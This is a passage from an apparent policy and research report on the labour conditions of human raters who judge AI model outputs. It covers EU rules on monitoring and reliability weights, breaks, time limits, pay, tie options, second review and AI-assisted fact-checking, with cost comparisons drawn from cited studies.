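Raters can disguise other signals too. Someone who knows that fast judgments attract attention can decide in five seconds and wait another thirty before clicking. The rater then looks careful in the log, and a method that learned from response times would train on a misleading one.

Monitoring can also add to the strain it measures. The directive's preamble warns that automated management can raise stress and anxiety by speeding up work and leaving people insecure. If distress rose after a company introduced a distress score, the company might need to consider whether the scoring was contributing to it.

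### Weights that raters can't see or challenge

The law protects raters less when a developer gives their feedback a low weight in training, such as 0.2, than when they lose a shift. They are also less able to contest the weight, because they would not notice it. The Platform Work Directive gives workers an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, such as those about pay, hours or access to tasks. A developer that uses the weight only in the loss function can argue that the weight affects the model and not the worker. The platform would still have to disclose that it monitors performance, which data it collects and why, but perhaps not how it calculates the weight. If it later used the same weight to decide who gets tasks, it would also have to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance.

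The GDPR may fill part of that gap, because it lets people request a copy of their personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A reliability weight attached to a named rater is a very similar assessment. But the vendor may know the rater's name and not the weight, while the developer may know the weight but identify the rater only by a number. A request to either could then fail to reveal the rater's weight unless their contract requires them to match the records.

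Showing raters their weight doesn't help them much if nobody can say what would change it. If the weight comes from gold questions, a rater can ask to see the ones they failed and argue that the answer key was wrong. Raters have nothing definite to dispute when the weight comes from agreement with colleagues or from a language model's estimate of bias. This strengthens the earlier case for simple, published rules, even where a more complicated estimate would predict errors slightly better.

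### When measuring strain protects raters

A company that never measures its raters' strain can deny that the strain exists. The workers who reported lasting mental harm from reading abusive text had few records to support their claims, and researchers still don't know how much of this text preference raters see. Measurement could show that a nine-hour shift is too long or that one team gets most of the disturbing prompts.

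EU law already requires platforms to evaluate the psychosocial risks that their automated systems create for workers, and forbids using those systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. A company can comply with both these rules and the ban on data about individuals' psychological state by studying the work instead of the person. It can record hours, time limits and disturbing prompts, and it can survey a whole team anonymously if the team is large enough that nobody can guess who gave which answer.

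The argument that screening protects raters depends on their losing nothing by being honest about their mental state. If a flag leads to a paid 15-minute break, a false alarm costs the company $4 at the $16 an hour that some of Google's raters earned. With hourly checks and a 10% false-alarm rate, false alarms would cost about $3.20 per eight-hour shift, or 2.5% of the rater's wages.

Protecting raters also depends on keeping data about their mental state apart from every other use. The European Commission insists on this for the rare emotion-recognition systems it would allow at work, along with strict limits on time and scale. It says employers should consider whether a less intrusive method would do, and it suggests an expert's written opinion as one possible safeguard. Keeping the data separate makes sense for any measure of strain. If a welfare score also sets a training weight, raters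 have to trust that the weight will never affect their pay or their next contract, and many would sensibly say they feel fine. The case for protecting raters therefore doesn't justify weighting their judgments by mental state. If anything, it counts against weighting, which could make the data needed to protect them unreliable.

Raters also need enough power to enforce such promises. Under the directive, a platform must give workers' representatives detailed information about monitoring systems before using them. The representatives may have an expert examine the plans, and the platform must pay for this if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Where no such rules apply, raters could get the same rights through a union agreement or a contract with the vendor, but not through a privacy notice they must accept before starting work.

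A developer may still want to know how much accuracy falls over a shift. Outside researchers could measure this in a short study of volunteers, paying them the same whatever the results. The researchers would not share individual records with the vendor or the developer, and would give the developer only averages, such as the error rate for the ninth hour.

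## Improving the work instead of weighting the worker

If a study found that raters became much less accurate in the ninth hour, the developer could give ninth-hour judgments less weight or stop asking for them. Stopping requires no record of anyone's mental state. It also makes better use of the developer's money, because a low weight only limits the damage from a poor judgment that the developer has already paid for.

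Developers can also change breaks, time limits, pay, answer options, the order of the work and the help raters get. Few researchers have tested these changes on people comparing model outputs, so most of the evidence comes from people who checked facts, judged search results or did small online tasks.

### Fewer careful judgments or more hurried ones

The main objection to slower work is that each judgment costs more. To compare costs, score each correct judgment as +1 and each wrong one as −1. A rater with accuracy p then averages 2p − 1, with a variance of 4p(1 − p), which is close to 1 when p is near one half. As with randomly reversed judgments, the number of judgments needed falls with the square of this average, so the information in n judgments is roughly:

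n(2p − 1)²

A judgment at 60% accuracy adds 0.04 and one at 70% adds 0.16, or four times as much.

In a hypothetical project, a $1,600 budget buys 100 hours of rating at $16 an hour. A careful judgment takes ten minutes and is right 70% of the time, while a hurried one takes five minutes and is right 60% of the time. The raters err independently, and their pay is the only cost.

| How the developer spends $1,600 | Judgments | Information |
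|---|---|---|
| All hurried | 1,200 | 48 |
| Mixed, with equal weights | 400 careful, 400 hurried | 72 |
| Mixed, with hurried judgments at half weight (the ideal) | 400 careful, 400 hurried | 80 |
| All careful | 600 | 96 |

Ideal weights add 11% to the information in the mixed data. Spending the same money on careful judgments alone adds 33%.

Hurrying raters is better if their accuracy falls less. At 65% accuracy, the 1,200 hurried judgments would contain 108 units of information, and the break-even point is about 64%. Hurrying is also better if raters can work much faster. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, pushed workers to label items so quickly that errors were expected, then corrected the errors by randomising the order of items and modelling response delays. They often achieved a tenfold speed-up on tasks such as checking images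 and classifying topics. By the formula, a tenfold speed-up would justify a fall in accuracy from 70% to 57%. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) explains that this approach suits tasks where workers answer with one button press and software can combine the answers by vote. Raters can also record a preference with one press, but they cannot read two long responses ten times faster.

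Real working rates give a closer result. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. In the first round, people completed 25.2 ratings an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, the same pool, now more practised, completed 13.0 an hour, and those without AI help were right 82.7% of the time. The formula gives the faster round a slight advantage, 6.4 units an hour to 5.6. But dividing by the variance, which matters at accuracies this far above one half, reverses the order (8.5 to 9.7). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because practice differed between rounds and the later rate includes people who had AI help.

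The formula overstates the value of extra votes on the same item when raters make the same mistakes. Five independent raters, each 75.1% accurate, would reach about 90% accuracy by majority vote. In Jain and colleagues' first round, majority votes from an average of 5.5 ratings reached only 80.6%, so people evidently tended to get the same sentences wrong. A developer who chooses speed should probably use it to collect ratings on new pairs rather than more votes on old ones.

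### Breaks and shorter sessions

Breaks give attention time to recover, and shorter sessions end before it lapses. The closest trial of breaks used crowdsourcing tasks that didn't involve model outputs. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk at least an hour's work rating Wikipedia articles, matching database entries or identifying images. Some worked without breaks, while others got short breaks with either a comic or a gambling game. Each of the nine combinations of task and break condition had 30 workers.

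The comic kept people working longer on the articles and the database entries. The game did so only on the articles, and it made people leave the image task sooner. Neither break changed accuracy significantly. The researchers counted longer work as a success, but a developer worried about fatigue might not, so breaks need to come with a limit on total hours.

Even a small gain in accuracy would justify a break. A paid 15-minute break takes up about 3% of an eight-hour shift. By the formula above, it would make up for the lost time if it raised accuracy from 70% to 70.3%, an improvement far too small for a trial of this size to detect.

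In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) suggest capping the number of items a person judges in a session or a day. They analysed the work of people who rate search results for Microsoft's Bing and found that scores drifted upwards by about one point in 100 for each hour of a session. But they didn't test whether a cap would help.

### Time limits and pay

Time limits improved the work in the best trial, though a looser limit should help raters who would otherwise run out of time to read. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowd workers to judge documents' relevance to a topic, with various time limits or none. Judgments agreed best with those of professional assessors when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document. In his doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena suggests that too much time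 may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers.

This is a good reason to keep some limit, but not to rush preference raters. People can often tell what a document is about by skimming it, whereas two 500-word responses take about four minutes to read, before any fact-checking. A sensible limit would depend on text length. No published trial appears to have varied the time limit for people comparing model responses.

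How raters are paid can also encourage them to rush. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) distinguishes flat fees per task, pay for time and pay for quality, and notes that flat fees are the most popular because most platforms offer them by default. At $1 per comparison, a rater who spends two and a half minutes on each instead of five earns $24 an hour instead of $12. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but it gives raters a reason to work slowly, and employers can still set tight deadlines. The Google raters were paid hourly and had their time per task halved.

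Hourly pay doesn't prevent fatigue either. Microsoft paid the Bing judges by the hour, trained them and audited their work, but the judges still spent less time on each label as a session went on. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with more incentive to hurry, but they had no such group to compare. Gooding and colleagues paid their six summary raters a daily rate regardless of output to encourage careful work, and didn't test other ways of paying them.

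### A "no preference" option

Raters who see no difference between two responses often have to choose one anyway. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that annotation guidelines typically exclude ties, although MultiPref includes them.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, 10% prefer B and 30% have no preference. If the last group has to choose and picks at random, A gets 75% of the votes, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a score gap of 1.10. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues, using simulated ties, that forced choices of this kind distort the learned strength of preference. Dropping the ties causes a different error, because A then gets 86% of the remaining votes and the gap grows to 1.79. A formula that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 uses all three shares:

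P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − c)

The constant c sets how large a difference must be before raters express a preference. Swapping A and B gives the probability that raters prefer B, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. In this example, c is 0.90 and the gap is 1.30.

Raters might also use a tie option to avoid hard comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know", which could mean that people invent fewer opinions or that they put in less effort. No published trial appears to have given preference raters the same pairs with and without a tie option. A developer could detect skipping by including some pairs with an obvious difference and checking who marks them as ties. A separate "can't judge" button would also help, because a rater who can't follow two pieces of code should pass them to a specialist instead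 of recording a tie.

### Random order

If the software sends raters short chats in the morning and long technical answers in the evening, tired raters will make most of their mistakes on the technical answers. Random order doesn't prevent those mistakes, but it spreads them across all kinds of prompt, which distorts the model's scores less.

The Bing judges saw items in random order and still showed signs of fatigue. Their first label also influenced about the next ten. Thomas and colleagues had no fixed-order group, so they couldn't measure how much randomising helped.

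They also recommend sending out results from all competing systems at the same time. Average scores varied by hour, from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 above it, and this variation could hide the difference between two versions of a search engine. Preference comparisons avoid much of this problem because the same rater judges both responses at the same moment, so a generous mood raises both. But comparisons are still open to position bias. Even experienced Bing judges preferred whichever results page was on the left about 2% more often, so each response should appear equally often on each side.

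A developer could instead schedule the hardest comparisons for the start of a shift. That might prevent more mistakes than random order, but it would make the effect of tiredness harder to measure.

### A second look at doubtful items

A second rater can catch mistakes, but checking every comparison doubles the cost. In OpenAI's study of summaries, using the most common answer from three raters would have increased agreement from 72% to 77%. According to Gooding and colleagues, OpenAI instead collected about one judgment per summary because it wanted more data.

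Checking only doubtful items is cheaper, if the developer can find them. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people agreed more with one another on pairs that AI ratings clearly separated. It proposes sending pairs with ambiguous AI ratings to more people, but doesn't test the idea. Raters' behaviour is another clue to which items are doubtful. Gooding and colleagues found that agreement was related to how often people changed their top choice before submitting it.

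Jain and colleagues tested a version in which people gave the second opinion on an AI model's fact-checking. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. For the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the model's answer with the human raters' majority vote. The model was right on 60.5% of these sentences and the majority vote on 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences, which probably exaggerates the gain slightly.

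The method worked less well on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions about science, long passages, facts and deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

On questions of taste, a second rater provides another opinion, not a correction. The developer should keep both judgments.

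### AI help with checking long answers

An AI assistant can split a long answer into separate claims and look up evidence for each, so a rater has less to search for and remember. Jain and colleagues ran the best trial of this on model outputs, assigning separate groups of about 72 people to work without help or with one of nine versions of an AI fact-checker. On the 280 doubtful sentences, unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only the search results and selected quotations. No other version produced a significant improvement.

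People relied too heavily on the versions that also gave the AI's reasoning and conclusion. With those versions, they were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When majority votes from people with this evidence replaced the AI's doubtful answers, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

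In the later round, after people had practiced, evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the version with the AI's reasoning, conclusion and confidence made people less accurate. A developer who introduces an assistant therefore needs to keep testing it against unassisted work.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's 37.7%. The gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions rather than catching the AI's errors. On questions about long passages, splitting each question into parts and having people answer the parts the AI was unsure about raised accuracy by 25 points. But that result comes from 30 questions at most, and the method didn't help people detect deception.

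*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation with the answer might always defer to the AI, which could defeat the purpose of having a person judge. The risk depends partly on the rater, since *Bias in the Loop* found that people who viewed AI more favourably left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on the AI less when asked to decide before seeing its advice. All these trials used questions with correct answers, so they don't support letting an assistant advise on which reply is kinder.

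### Keeping a small audit

Raters will have bad nights and family troubles even under good working conditions. In April 2021, a Bing quality score that usually moved by about 0.1 points a day fell by almost 1.5, mainly because of labels from a few countries. Thomas and colleagues knew of no change to the search engine or the workload that would explain it. The fall coincided with the start of a religious festival, and they suspected some judges were tired or hungry, though they couldn't confirm this. When they collected new labels, the score returned to normal.

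A developer can look for such shifts by repeating a small set of comparisons, including some gold questions, at different times. The developer can pool the results across a team, so the audit doesn't require scoring anyone's mental state.

Asking raters whether a change helped isn't enough. In a study by Gooding and colleagues, all six raters said a new tool for highlighting words was useful, but one had never used it. The researchers suspected that people might praise a tool to protect their jobs.
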